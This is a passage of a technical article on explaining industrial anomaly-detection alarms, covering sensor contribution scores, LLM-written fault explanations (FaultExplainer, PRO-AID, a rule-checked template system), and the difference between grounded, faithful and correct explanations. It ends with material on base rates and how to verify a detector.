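| 2 and 2 | (2, −1) | 30.5 / 14.7 | 26.1 / 19.2 | 44.3 / 41.3 |

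The first row illustrates a theorem by Alcala and Qin. If one sensor fails while all the others are exactly at their means, partial decomposition and reconstruction never rank a healthy sensor above the failed one. But a running plant is seldom exactly at its means, and the guarantee does not cover the other two rows.

Smearing also tends to be worse between strongly correlated sensors, yet the same correlation allows T² to detect faults that separate limits would miss.

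Van den Kerkhof and colleagues measured the effect on six simulated sensors driven by three underlying variables, with 3,000 faulty samples for each size of fault. They compared contributions with a much simpler method, which picks the sensor furthest from its mean. Contributions did better only for small faults when one sensor had failed, and the simpler method was right more often overall when two had failed. Complete decomposition of the statistic for the discarded directions found the right sensors in at most 7% of the two-sensor cases. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues advise using contributions only if the principal components have a sound physical interpretation.

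### Scoring the pair, or adding a sensor

One remedy is to report the disagreement itself. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser extend the Shapley value to pairs of sensors. In the example, their formula assigns 42.6 of the 45 points to the two pressures jointly and only 1.2 to each pressure alone. With these figures, an explanation layer could accurately report that the alarm comes almost entirely from a mismatch between two readings. The operator would then know to compare the two vessels instead of suspecting either one.

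A third sensor can break the tie. Suppose it is on another connected vessel, has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other two sensors, and reads 1.5. T² rises to 60.3, with the second sensor contributing 29.7 and the others 15.3 each. The faulty sensor now ranks first, although the two healthy sensors still account for about half of the score.

Reconstruction gives a clearer answer. If the calculation replaces the second reading with the value that best fits the other two, T² falls to 2.4, far below the 99% limit of 11.3 for three sensors. If it replaces the first or third reading instead, T² is still 45. The second reading is plainly the one that doesn't fit. The calculation can't distinguish a drifting transmitter from a real loss of pressure in the vessel, since both would produce the same three numbers.

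### Why the top sensor may be a symptom

People often treat the variable with the largest contribution as the cause. *Time-varying Multivariate Statistical Process Control for Solar Photovoltaic Monitoring* (2024) describes a solar plant in which T² reached 46.65 against a limit of 5.24. The direct-current voltage had the largest contribution, and the paper identifies it as the root cause. A plot of the data shows the voltage fluctuating at that moment, but the voltage is a measurement, and something in the plant or the instrument must have made it fluctuate.

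*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes a detector trained on 50 identical ventilation units that heat and cool offices. In one unit, the hot-water supply failed and the water temperature dropped. The method attributed the anomaly to the heating valve, which had opened further than normal to compensate. The valve was working correctly, so a technician who took the attribution as the cause would have checked the wrong part.

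Automatic control makes such cases likely in industrial plants too. A controller holds a temperature steady by moving a valve, so the temperature may look normal while the valve's position is abnormal. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) also explains that a detector recognises some sensors' deviations sooner than others', so a downstream sensor that responds abruptly can set off an alarm before the sensor at the origin. The size of a deviation is not a reliable guide to the cause either. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that a variable that only passes a disturbance on can shift more than one of the true causes does.

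Good detection does not guarantee good attribution either. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) tested whether the scores from three methods that detected anomalies well also identified the affected variables. The methods did hardly better than random choice at this. They did worst on disk faults that affected an average of 4 or 12 variables and best on anomalies that affected about 140, where a random guess has a good chance of being right. These were computer faults, and results may differ for a chemical plant.

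The variable with the highest attribution can also be the cause of the fault. In *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023), a neural network learned to recognise Tennessee Eastman faults from labelled examples. Its highest SHAP scores were for the stripper temperature in Fault 10 and the reactor temperature in Fault 11, which the paper regards as the root causes. The actual cause of Fault 10 is the temperature of the C feed, which has no sensor, but that feed enters the stripper, so an operator who checked the stripper temperature would be looking in the right part of the plant.

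*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, states that such scores do not identify causes. An explanation layer that names a cause has to get it from another source.

### FaultExplainer from start to finish

In FaultExplainer, the additional knowledge comes from a description of the plant and from whatever the language model learned in training. Because FaultExplainer's detector uses principal component analysis, the contribution of sensor j becomes

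cⱼ = xⱼ × Σᵢ (tᵢ / λᵢ) pⱼᵢ,

where tᵢ is the reading's projection onto direction i, λᵢ is the normal variance in that direction and pⱼᵢ is the weight of sensor j in it. The sum covers only the directions that the detector keeps. This is again partial decomposition, so the scores are exact Shapley values for this T², and smearing affects them as well.

The language model receives only the six variables with the highest scores. The description of the plant distinguishes the variables that the control system can adjust from those it can only measure, so the language model can identify a valve movement as a response. The model must then propose three causes and explain how each would produce the deviations.

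Much of the information is lost before it reaches the model. The prompt contains only 6 of 53 variables at a single moment, so it does not show whether a variable jumped, drifted or fluctuated. It also gives deviations as percentages of the mean, whereas T² measures deviation relative to normal variation. The percentages do not show how unusual a deviation is, because a 2% change may be remarkable for a steady temperature and trivial for a noisy flow.

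Khan and colleagues tested two prompts with GPT-4o and o1-preview on the 11 faults the detector had found. In the first, they listed the 15 historical root causes and asked for the three most likely. In the second, they gave no list and asked for three causes in the model's own words, as if the plant had never had such a fault before. Both models date from 2024, so the scores do not measure what current models can do.

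| Result on 11 detected faults | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Random choice from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| List supplied, accepted cause among the three | 7 | 9 | about 4.1 |
| List supplied, accepted cause ranked first | 4 | 5 | about 1.5 |
| No list, correct or related cause among the three | 8 | 8 | not applicable |

Khan and colleagues report the first and last rows. The second row follows from their table of answers, and the figures for random guessing follow from how they scored those answers. They accepted several labels for some faults because one snapshot cannot distinguish between, for example, a step in the feed composition and random variation in it. For Fault 11, any of three labels counted as correct. Even so, both models did clearly better than chance, although an operator who acted only on the first suggestion would have been wrong more often than right.

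GPT-4o gave Fault 6, the loss of the A feed, as one of its three answers for each of the 11 faults. For Fault 10, it ranked this cause first even though the flow of A had risen sharply, and it explained the rise as compensation for a "perceived loss". An operator could reject that explanation by checking the flow meter.

The scores without the list are not directly comparable to those with it, because accepting a "related" cause is a looser standard than requiring the correct label. Still, the answers given without the list were sometimes better. Fault 5 is a step change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. o1-preview proposed three other faults when it had the list, but its second suggestion without the list was poor cooling in the condenser.

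For Fault 2, o1-preview used six numbers to produce a causal explanation. This fault increases the amount of the inert component B in a feed. B in the purge had risen by 5.63%, the purge flow by 20.96% and B in the reactor feed by 4.17%. o1-preview inferred that more B was entering the plant and that the control system had opened the purge valve to prevent a build-up. GPT-4o proposed higher reactor pressure or flow, which gives little indication of where the trouble started.

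### Errors from the choice of variables

Khan and colleagues attribute several failures to how variables were selected. Fault 13 is a slow change in the reaction kinetics. The six selected variables were three pressures, each up by less than 2%, and three compositions, including that of component D in the purge, which fell by 17.85%. Without the list, o1-preview concluded that less D was entering the plant and traced all six deviations through the reactions to that shortage.

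The plant has a flow meter on the D feed whose reading would test this idea directly, but the prompt did not include it. A better language model might have generated a request for it, but no model could have derived the reading from the six numbers.

Khan and colleagues seem only partly right that o1-preview mistakenly attributed Fault 10 to a failing reaction because the selected variables had no direct relation to the cause. One of the six variables was the stripper temperature, which had risen by 2.45% and which the neural-network study treats as the fault's root cause. The selection therefore included a useful clue, along with a much larger percentage change in the flow of A. The error probably came from both the way the prompt presented the evidence and the model's reasoning.

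Sending all 53 variables would avoid some omissions but also give the model more symptoms to build a story from. Khan and colleagues suggest choosing variables with engineering knowledge or causal methods. Either would bring in information about how the plant works before the language model starts writing.

### PRO-AID and physical balances

PRO-AID is a physics-based diagnostic model from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected it to GPT-4 and tested the combination on a loop that purifies liquid sodium.

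PRO-AID contains equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in each component, with parameters fitted to data from the plant. If the sensors and equipment are healthy, the two sides of each equation should agree. The difference between them is a residual, and a residual that is clearly not zero means something in that equation is wrong.

The loop includes a heat exchanger in which sodium flows past itself in opposite directions. In simplified form, with equal flows and no heat lost to the surroundings, the hot side should cool by as much as the cold side warms up:

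r = (hot inlet − hot outlet) − (cold outlet − cold inlet) = 0.

In the test, the facility's operators added 10 °C to the hot-outlet thermocouple's reading. In the simplified equation, this would change r from 0 to −10. A 10 °C error in any of the other three thermocouples could do the same, so the engineer can't tell from a single balance which thermocouple is wrong, as with the two pressures.

PRO-AID uses more equations to distinguish between the possible faults. It can calculate some temperatures from other measurements and use these "virtual sensors" in place of the real ones. About a minute after the operators introduced the error, five residuals became active. Three of them each left out a different one of the other thermocouples. If one of those thermocouples had been faulty, the residual that left it out should have stayed near zero. All three were active, which ruled out the other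 thermocouples.

A flow meter and the hot-outlet thermocouple both appear in all five equations. To rule out the flow meter, PRO-AID also needs the residuals that remained inactive. Each fault has its own pattern of active and inactive residuals, and only a fault in the hot-outlet thermocouple matched the pattern in the test.

GPT-4 put this result into words. It named the faulty thermocouple, listed the five residuals and the sensors behind them, and, when asked, explained that any other fault would have produced a different pattern. An engineer can check each of these statements against the equations. PRO-AID supplies GPT-4 with updated diagnostic results, so the test provides no evidence that GPT-4 could have found the fault on its own, although Dave and colleagues write that the language model "employs logical reasoning to deduce the fault diagnosis".

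The language model was less reliable when it described individual sensors. It reported that a healthy thermocouple had a steadily rising mean and increasingly inconsistent readings, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was correct, but the same description could also have supported a diagnosis of a fault.

This was one demonstration with one artificial fault, so it does not show how often PRO-AID misses faults or raises false alarms. The equations are approximations, and a residual can also become active because the model no longer fits the plant. Building the equations takes engineering work that T² does not require, but the diagnosis rests on a stated physical relation, so an engineer who doubts it knows which equation to examine.

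### Testing causes against normal behaviour

If nobody has written the physical equations, a program can try to learn normal behaviour from data and use it to compare possible causes. *MATERO-RCA* (2026) describes a method that learns how variables normally respond to one another, then looks for a set of variables whose repair would make the rest of the record consistent with those responses. The idea is the same as replacing one pressure to see whether T² returns to normal, but this method uses learned mechanisms instead of a table of correlations.

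Seven of the method's nine errors involved faults that had pushed the plant into conditions almost absent from the normal data. In those seven cases, the method still found every true cause, but it added a downstream variable to account for behaviour it could not predict. In one, it correctly named a flow's split ratio but wrongly added a tank's level. In another of the nine errors, a variable and the one that drives it received the same score, 0.25, and the method chose the wrong one.

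*Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (2026) presents a method that estimates quantities that no sensor measures, then looks for the part of the plant where symptoms begin. With virtual sensors for pump speed, the method identified the faulty pump in 29 of 30 recordings, compared with 25 when the predictor was trained in a cruder way. On the Tennessee Eastman Process, the added rules did not consistently improve the results, and false alarms limit the method's use for continuous monitoring. The method works when the faulty part shows a lasting symptom before other parts do.

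For the two vessels, a program would also have to distinguish a bad measurement from a real change in the plant. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) presents a method for doing this that tolerates a little measurement noise but becomes less reliable when the noise is heavy. In principle, a wrong reading does not affect the process, while a blocked line changes other flows and pressures. But if an automatic controller uses the drifting transmitter, it will act on the wrong value and disturb the plant, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart.

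### Two meanings of "because"

The word "because" in an explanation of an alarm can mean that a sensor's reading changed the detector's score or that a fault changed the sensor's reading. The detector's calculations can support the first claim, but the second is about the plant and needs evidence from the plant.

| Sentence in an explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The alarm sounded because the two pressures disagree. | T² and the score for the pair |
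| The alarm sounded because the second pressure does not fit the others. | A third pressure, and a T² that returns to normal only when the second reading is replaced |
| The second pressure reads low because its transmitter has drifted. | A calibrated gauge that shows normal pressure in the vessel |
| The second pressure is low because the line is blocked. | A gauge that confirms the low pressure, and no flow through the line |

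A language model can write all four sentences with equal fluency from the same alarm. An explanation layer for T² should state the first sentence as a finding and present a drifted transmitter or a blocked line as possibilities, each with the check that would confirm it. A layer backed by a diagnostic model like PRO-AID can name a fault if it also names the violated balances. Either way, the operator can see which part of the explanation to test before sending someone to replace a transmitter.

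## Faithful explanations of wrong decisions

A language model's explanation can describe a detector's decision accurately and still mislead the operator, because the decision may be wrong. An explanation is grounded if every fact in it appears in the evidence the language model received. It is faithful to the detector's decision if it reflects what produced that decision. It is correct if the cause it gives is what happened in the plant.

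An engineer can check grounding by comparing the explanation with the evidence. Checking faithfulness also requires knowing how the detector works, and checking correctness requires information from the plant.

### One drifting thermometer, three explanations

Suppose the thermometer on a heated vessel drifts upward by 0.4 °C while the real temperature stays the same. The detector attributes a rise to the process if the vessel could have warmed that fast, and otherwise to the instrument. This drift is slow, so the detector reports a process change. The language model receives the size of the rise, its speed and the noise level of the signal.

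| Explanation | Grounded | Faithful to the detector's decision | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process changed: the reading rose by 0.4 °C, no faster than the vessel can warm up. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The process changed: the reading rose by 0.4 °C and the noise stayed normal. | Yes | No | No |
| The thermometer has drifted, as its overdue calibration suggests. | No | No | Yes |

The explanation that mentions the speed of warming describes the decision as well as any text could, but an operator who relies on it will look for a heat source that does not exist. The explanation about calibration is correct only by chance, since the evidence contains nothing about calibration.

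Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not use the right answers, because a good method has to explain wrong decisions as well as it explains right ones. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people perform with an explanation. In their invented example, a program highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better because they trust the sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights do not reflect what the classifier did. *RFEval* (2026) examined language models' own reasoning and found no reliable relation between accuracy and faithfulness after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

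Researchers use these words inconsistently. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that answer questions about a company, calls an answer "faithful" if the available evidence supports it, which is the definition of "grounded" given above.

Developers often measure grounding but not correctness. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that summarises the condition of machines from maintenance records and meter readings. In tests, a second language model judged fewer than 1% of the system's statements unsupported. When the prompt included the criteria for each condition, the system's overall verdict agreed with a fixed set of rules about 90% of the time. Neither figure measures how many of the machines marked "Needs Attention" had anything wrong with them.

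*SCORE-LM* (Mallick and Choi, 2026) counts wrong faults separately from unsupported observations. Its language model turns the output of a radar-fault classifier into maintenance advice, and it named the right fault in 62 of 75 answers. The classifier always chooses one of four faults because it has no output for a healthy radar. If the radar were healthy, a faithful explanation of the classifier's output would therefore describe a fault that did not exist.

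### Detectors decide and a language model writes

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested a system that keeps the decision and the wording strictly apart. Its detectors watch a single sensor on a simulated tank or heated vessel. When the readings depart from normal, they choose one of four verdicts:

- *Process change*: the measured quantity really moved. The typical sign is a shift to a new level, no faster than the process allows.
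- *Instrument fault*: the sensor is failing. Its signal may jump impossibly fast, become noisier, stick at one value or hit a ceiling.
- *Data-path corruption*: something altered the value between the sensor and the software. Readings may go missing, fall outside the possible range or exactly repeat an earlier stretch.
- *Undetermined*: the evidence does not settle the cause, for example because the level is still moving after 240 seconds.

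A language model running on a local computer receives the verdict, the evidence behind it and a list of eight permitted next checks, two for each verdict. It returns a cause, a short explanation and one of the checks in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Six mechanical rules then determine whether the reply is accepted.

If the model does not answer, or its reply breaks any of the six rules, the operator receives a template instead. The template gives the detectors' verdict and what it means, the first two lines of evidence, the times and the first permitted check. It satisfies all the rules by design, so the operator never sees a text that breaks one.

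The rule for numbers is the most exact of the six. A number x written with d decimals passes if the facts contain some number a for which

|x − a| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ.

In one incident, the model Qwen2.5 32B wrote that the vessel temperature had "changed by 4.23σ from the baseline" at a plausible rate, "indicating a genuine process change". Here σ is the standard deviation of the sensor's normal noise, about 0.1 °C for this vessel. Because 4.23 has two decimals, a supporting value in the evidence must be within 0.005 of it. If the evidence contained exactly 4.23, the model could also have written 4.2, since the margin for one decimal is 0.05, but not 4.3, which differs by 0.07.

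| Rule | Requirement | Why the sample passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One JSON object with the three text fields | The reply has this form |
| Cause | The stated cause is the detectors' verdict | Both are "process change" |
| Numbers | Every number matches one in the facts | The facts contain 4.23 or a value that rounds to it |
| Next check | The check is on the list for that verdict | The model chose one of the two process checks |
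| No contradiction | No sentence asserts another cause, according to a list of phrases | The sentence mentions only a process change |
| Length | At most 80 words | The sentence has 18 |

Every rule compares the reply with the detectors' output or with a fixed requirement. None of them compares it with the vessel.

### What the rules let through

Klymenko ran the system on 260 incidents, 20 for each of 13 types of simulated fault. Four models wrote explanations, one of them twice, through two different software frameworks. Of the 1,300 replies, 1,296 passed the rules. The other four came from Mistral 7B, and each lacked a closing brace.

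| Model | Accepted, of 260 | Accepted texts that quote a measurement | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 260 | 13.8% | 0.23 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 260 | 15.0% | 0.47 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B, other framework | 260 | 15.4% | 0.46 s |
| Mistral 7B | 256 | 44.9% | 0.61 s |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 260 | 64.6% | 14.7 s |

The prompt stated the rules, so the high acceptance rate mainly shows that even small models can follow them. The rules do not require an explanation to be informative, and Llama 3.2 usually restated what the verdict means without citing any measurement. The template always includes two lines of evidence, so an operator would often have learned more if the rules had rejected Llama's text.

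The template also protects the operator when the model server fails. Klymenko simulated four kinds of failure in 40 calls, and all 40 returned the template within 10.3 seconds.

Klymenko read 50 of the accepted texts, ten from each run, and rated 46 as faithful to the detectors' decision and evidence. All four failures were among the 20 texts by Qwen2.5 7B. Three described growing noise as a bias, meaning a constant error in the readings, and one described an abrupt step as "bias or drift". A technician who looked for a constant error in a noisy sensor might find none and put the sensor back into service.

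Two other texts stated that a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds, when 40 seconds was the time between the first detection and the verdict. They passed because 40 appears in the facts and the rule does not check what a number refers to. *StructText* (2025) uses a similar check on text generated from tables and has the same limitation.

The only person who rated the texts had built the system. He rated only the match between text and decision, so an accurate account of a wrong decision counts as faithful.

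### The 26 wrong decisions

The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, of which 6 were process changes and 20 were instrument faults. Every accepted explanation of these incidents repeated the detectors' decision, as the rules require.

The five runs produced 130 replies about these incidents. These include the four rejected replies, which all concerned undetermined verdicts. Such verdicts count as wrong because every incident has a known cause. The other 126 explanations passed all six rules but named either the wrong cause or none.

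Most of the 20 instrument faults were probably drifting sensors. The 260 incidents include 20 drifts and come from the same simulations as those in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026), where the same detectors found 207 drifts using one sensor. They attributed 176 of these to the process, only two to the instrument and one to the data path, and left 28 undetermined.

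The detectors fail here because one sensor does not provide enough information. If the data path is healthy, the reading is

y = x + b + noise,

where x is the true temperature and b is the thermometer's bias. Adding 0.4 °C to x produces exactly the same readings as adding it to b, so no calculation on y alone can tell the two apart. The only help comes from physics: a rise too fast for the vessel must come from the instrument.

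A thermometer that drifted by 0.04σ a second would be 4.23σ off in under two minutes. The simulated vessel can warm up five times as fast as that, so the detectors would report a process change once the reading had settled. The language model could then write the sample sentence word for word. The sentence would match the thermometer's reading and the detectors' verdict, and the rate would be plausible, but the temperature in the vessel would not have changed. An operator who turned the heating down in response would make the vessel too cold.

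The rule about next checks makes this error harder to discover. After a verdict of process change, it rejects any reply that recommends one of the instrument checks, even though such a check would expose a drifting thermometer. If the verdict is undetermined, however, the explanation may name both a process change and an instrument fault as possibilities.

Another measurement can fix wrong diagnoses of slow changes, which better wording cannot. When Klymenko added a sensor that measures how fast the quantity is changing, the detectors attributed 198 of 213 drifts to the instrument. Returning "undetermined" for every slow change would be a worse remedy. The explanations would then accurately reflect what a single sensor can show, but the detectors would no longer diagnose real, slow process changes.

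### Could the language model have corrected the detectors?

The rules would be hard to defend if they prevented a capable model from pointing out mistakes. Klymenko therefore asked the four models to name the cause themselves. The models were right in 47% to 59% of the incidents when given the detectors' evidence without the verdict, and in 5% to 41% when given only the raw readings. The detectors were right in 90%.

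With the evidence, the 32B model scored 52.3%, only slightly higher than the 3B model's 51.5%. With the raw readings, Llama 3.2 answered "instrument" for 258 of the 260 incidents and Qwen2.5 7B for 259. Each scored about 38%, the share of instrument faults in the sample.

Qwen2.5 7B, the best of the four models at diagnosing from the evidence, named the right cause in 9 of the 26 incidents that the detectors had got wrong. It also contradicted the detectors in 89 of the 234 incidents that they had got right, so replacing their verdicts with its own would have reduced the number of correct verdicts from 234 to 154. The nine corrections may reflect little diagnostic skill, because the model tended to answer "instrument", and a program that always gave that answer would have been right in 20 of the 26. The other three models corrected one incident each.

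The comparison somewhat favours the detectors. The same author wrote the detectors and the simulated faults, and classified missing and out-of-range values as data-path corruption. The detectors got all 100 data-path incidents right, while the models got between 20 and 57. In a real plant, a broken sensor can also send impossible values, so it is not unreasonable to classify them as an instrument fault. The models also received only a summary of the evidence, without the full procedure the detectors use to weigh it.

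All four models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models might well choose better, and they could also use maintenance logs or readings from neighbouring sensors, which the simulated incidents did not include. But no model, however capable, could reliably recognise a slow drift from one sensor's readings alone.

Every incident in the experiment began with a simulated fault, so the models never had to explain a false alarm. No operators took part, so it is unknown whether they would find the explanations useful or notice the wrong ones.

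### Citing the violated rule

In *Detect First, Explain Later*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) similarly separate the two roles in a system that detects cyberattacks on industrial plants. Their detector uses a set of rules about how a plant should behave. For example, the flow into a tank should match the change in its level, and opening a valve should increase the flow. At each moment, it scores how badly the readings violate each rule and keeps the highest score. It raises an alarm when this score exceeds a threshold within a recent window and the violation persists.

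The language model, GPT-5-mini, receives a summary of the violated rules and must cite their identifiers in its explanation. In the published sample, it describes a lasting mismatch between flow and tank level, citing Constraint_04, and a mismatch in an actuator's state, citing Constraint_07. It concludes that these mismatches suggest "a potential integrity attack affecting process control". The explanation does not affect the alarm, and detection results were practically the same with and without the language model.

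An operator can check these citations by looking up Constraint_04, confirming that it concerns flow and level, and comparing the two trends to see whether the readings violated it. This would expose an invented violation or a misdescribed rule. Citing constraints is also a stronger safeguard than Klymenko's number rule, because an identifier refers to one particular relation, whereas a number can match the evidence by accident.

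A correct citation does not prove that the cited rule raised the alarm. The score at each moment depends only on the worst violation, so the readings can also violate another rule less severely without affecting the score. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in systems that answer questions from documents. A model may know from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answer from memory, and then cite a document that supports the answer but did not produce it. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were of this kind.

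The citation does not show that anyone attacked the plant, either. A leaking tank or a faulty level sensor could also break the rule that inflow matches the change in level. The broken rule shows only a mismatch, which the language model interprets as an attack. Kampourakis and colleagues assessed these interpretations only qualitatively, because the datasets do not label the stages of an attack.

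*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system by the same researchers, in which the language model itself classified the readings whenever the fixed rules gave no answer. A rule identifier could not have explained those classifications, because no rule had produced them.

The rule may also be wrong for the plant. Kampourakis and colleagues took the rules they had used on HAI, an industrial dataset, and applied them to BATADAL, a dataset from a water distribution network. The detector found 60% of the attacks on the network but raised 21 false alarms, and only 13% of the time windows it flagged contained an attack. The researchers attribute the low precision to rules that do not fully capture how the network behaves.

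An explanation of one of those false alarms could correctly cite a rule that the readings had violated and that had raised the alarm. An operator who looked up the rule and compared the trends would confirm every statement, even though nobody had attacked the network.

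## What it takes to verify a detector

Operators who compare an explanation with the trend display and find every statement true will tend to believe the alarm. After several such alarms they may come to trust the detector too. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The explanation is faithful to the detector's decision.
2. Its reasons look sensible to an expert.
3. So this alarm is right.
4. So the detector can be trusted.

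Each step can fail even when the ones before it hold.

### From a sensible reason to a trusted detector

An engineer can check whether an explanation of a T² alarm is faithful by comparing it with the detector's numbers. For a large neural network, the engineer can usually compare the explanation only with the output of an attribution method, and attribution methods also make errors.

Checking whether an explanation looks sensible is a weak test, because a language model can usually find a physical explanation that fits a few deviations. FaultExplainer's language model gave one for Fault 10 that was wrong. An expert can reject physically impossible explanations, but more than one possible explanation usually remains.

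An alarm can be wrong even when the reasons given for it are sensible, as the 26 wrong decisions in Klymenko's experiment showed. If normal readings resemble a fault, a faithful explanation of the false alarm will list those readings.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, an early paper on explanation methods, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used an image classifier that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Their method showed that the classifier had relied on the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They write that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)". The mistake is understandable, but an understandable mistake by a detector can still lead an operator to shut down a healthy pump.

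Even a correct alarm is weak evidence of how well the detector works overall, and its explanation contains no information about faults that raised no alarm. Suppose one detector catches 18 of 20 faults and another catches 18 of 60. If they raise the same alarms, an explanation layer could write the same texts for both, and nobody could tell from those texts that the second detector had missed 42 faults.

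### Counting the alarms

Faults are rare in most plants, so false alarms are more common than a detector's error rates suggest. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 time windows contain a fault. The detector raises an alarm for 90% of faults (its sensitivity) and for 1% of windows without a fault (its false-alarm rate).

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, with an explanation | 18 | about 100 | about 118 |
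| No alarm, no text | 2 | about 9,880 | about 9,882 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 118 alarms, or 15%, are real. In general, if s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of windows with a fault, the share of alarms that are real is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.18%. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because this detector is right in 99.0% of windows, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.8%.

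A language model can explain all 118 alarms fluently and faithfully. Reading the explanations helps an expert only to the extent that those for real alarms are more convincing than those for false ones. If an expert accepts the explanations for 95% of the real alarms and 80% of the false ones, about 97 alarms remain, of which 17 are real, so the share of real alarms rises only from 15% to 18%.

The two missed faults are even harder to find. If engineers inspected 500 randomly chosen windows without an alarm, they would have about a 10% chance of including either one.

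The American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies make a similar point about base rates in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They advise plant owners to know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.

### How many trials are enough

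Engineers can estimate a miss rate by exposing the detector to known faults and counting the failures. Small tests leave a lot of room for error. If a detector really misses a share m of faults, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a perfect result:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

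| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A detector that catches 50 faults out of 50 may still have a true miss rate of nearly 6%. The PRO-AID demonstration had a single sensor fault, so its result is compatible with almost any miss rate. In the example with 20 faults, the detector missed two, so its true miss rate could be between about 1% and 32%.

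The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the faults the plant will have. Fifty repetitions of one sticking valve mostly measure how well the detector catches that particular fault. The Tennessee Eastman dataset has 500 runs of each fault, enough to estimate each fault's detection rate precisely, but those runs can't show how the detector would handle a leak that nobody simulated.

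### Building a test

Verifying a detector starts with data in which the start time of each fault is known. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025) provides such data from 119 distillation experiments across many mixtures and operating conditions. Experts annotated the anomalies and their causes.

Few operators can deliberately create abnormal conditions in a plant 119 times, so engineers also inject faults. They can add a false offset to a real sensor, as the operators of the sodium loop did, or switch on a disturbance in a simulator. They can also alter recorded data, for example by adding a slow drift to last month's temperatures. Altering records is easy and allows thousands of trials, but the altered records don't show how the automatic controllers would have responded to the fault.

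An evaluation should report results separately for each type and size of fault. An average over all faults can look good because easy faults dominate it, or because the researchers left out the hard ones, as many do with Faults 3, 9 and 15 of the Tennessee Eastman Process.

**Detection delay** is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. It matters as much as the miss rate, because an alarm that sounds after the protection system has tripped the plant comes too late for the operator to act on. A test should therefore set a deadline for each fault and count later alarms as misses.

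**Testing on later data and other units** shows whether what the detector learned holds beyond its training data. If each window contains 36 hourly readings and starts one hour after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 35 readings. A random split would then put near-copies of the training windows into the test set. This is a form of temporal leakage, which *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) lists among the known weaknesses of time-series studies. Engineers can avoid it by training on earlier months and testing on later ones, preferably with a gap between them. A detector meant for ten compressors also needs a test on a compressor that supplied no training data.

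Verifying a detector requires checking its sensors, because its output is only as reliable as its inputs. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare AI output with other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Sensor data unlike anything in the detector's training data need separate tests.

**Drift monitoring** continues after installation. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 works on how engineers watch machine-learning systems in use. They distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs; concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer; and label drift, a shift in the predictions, such as a rise in the share of windows with an alarm. Correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers use data drift and label drift as proxies for performance.

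The proxies can mislead in both directions. A new product grade may change the inputs without making the detector worse. If the number of alarms doubles from 118 to 236, the plant may be failing more often or the detector may be raising more false alarms, and only inspecting the equipment can show which. Retraining a detector on recent data is also risky, because the detector would learn to treat any slow, undetected fault in those data as normal.

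CISA and its partners recommend that testing start on test equipment and move to realistic non-production systems, with real hardware where possible. They also advise owners to set performance thresholds below which the plant goes back to its non-AI system. A plant can use such a threshold only if it keeps measuring the detector's performance after installation.

### Why benchmark scores can mislead

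Engineers often start with published results when they choose a detector, but many of those results are inflated. The best-known cause is a scoring rule called point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags any reading during a fault, the rule counts every reading in that fault as detected. The rule has some merit, since an operator may need only one alarm to react.

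Point adjustment can greatly raise a detector's score. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which a detector has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.20, for an F1 of 0.32. After point adjustment, the same alarms have a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.85.

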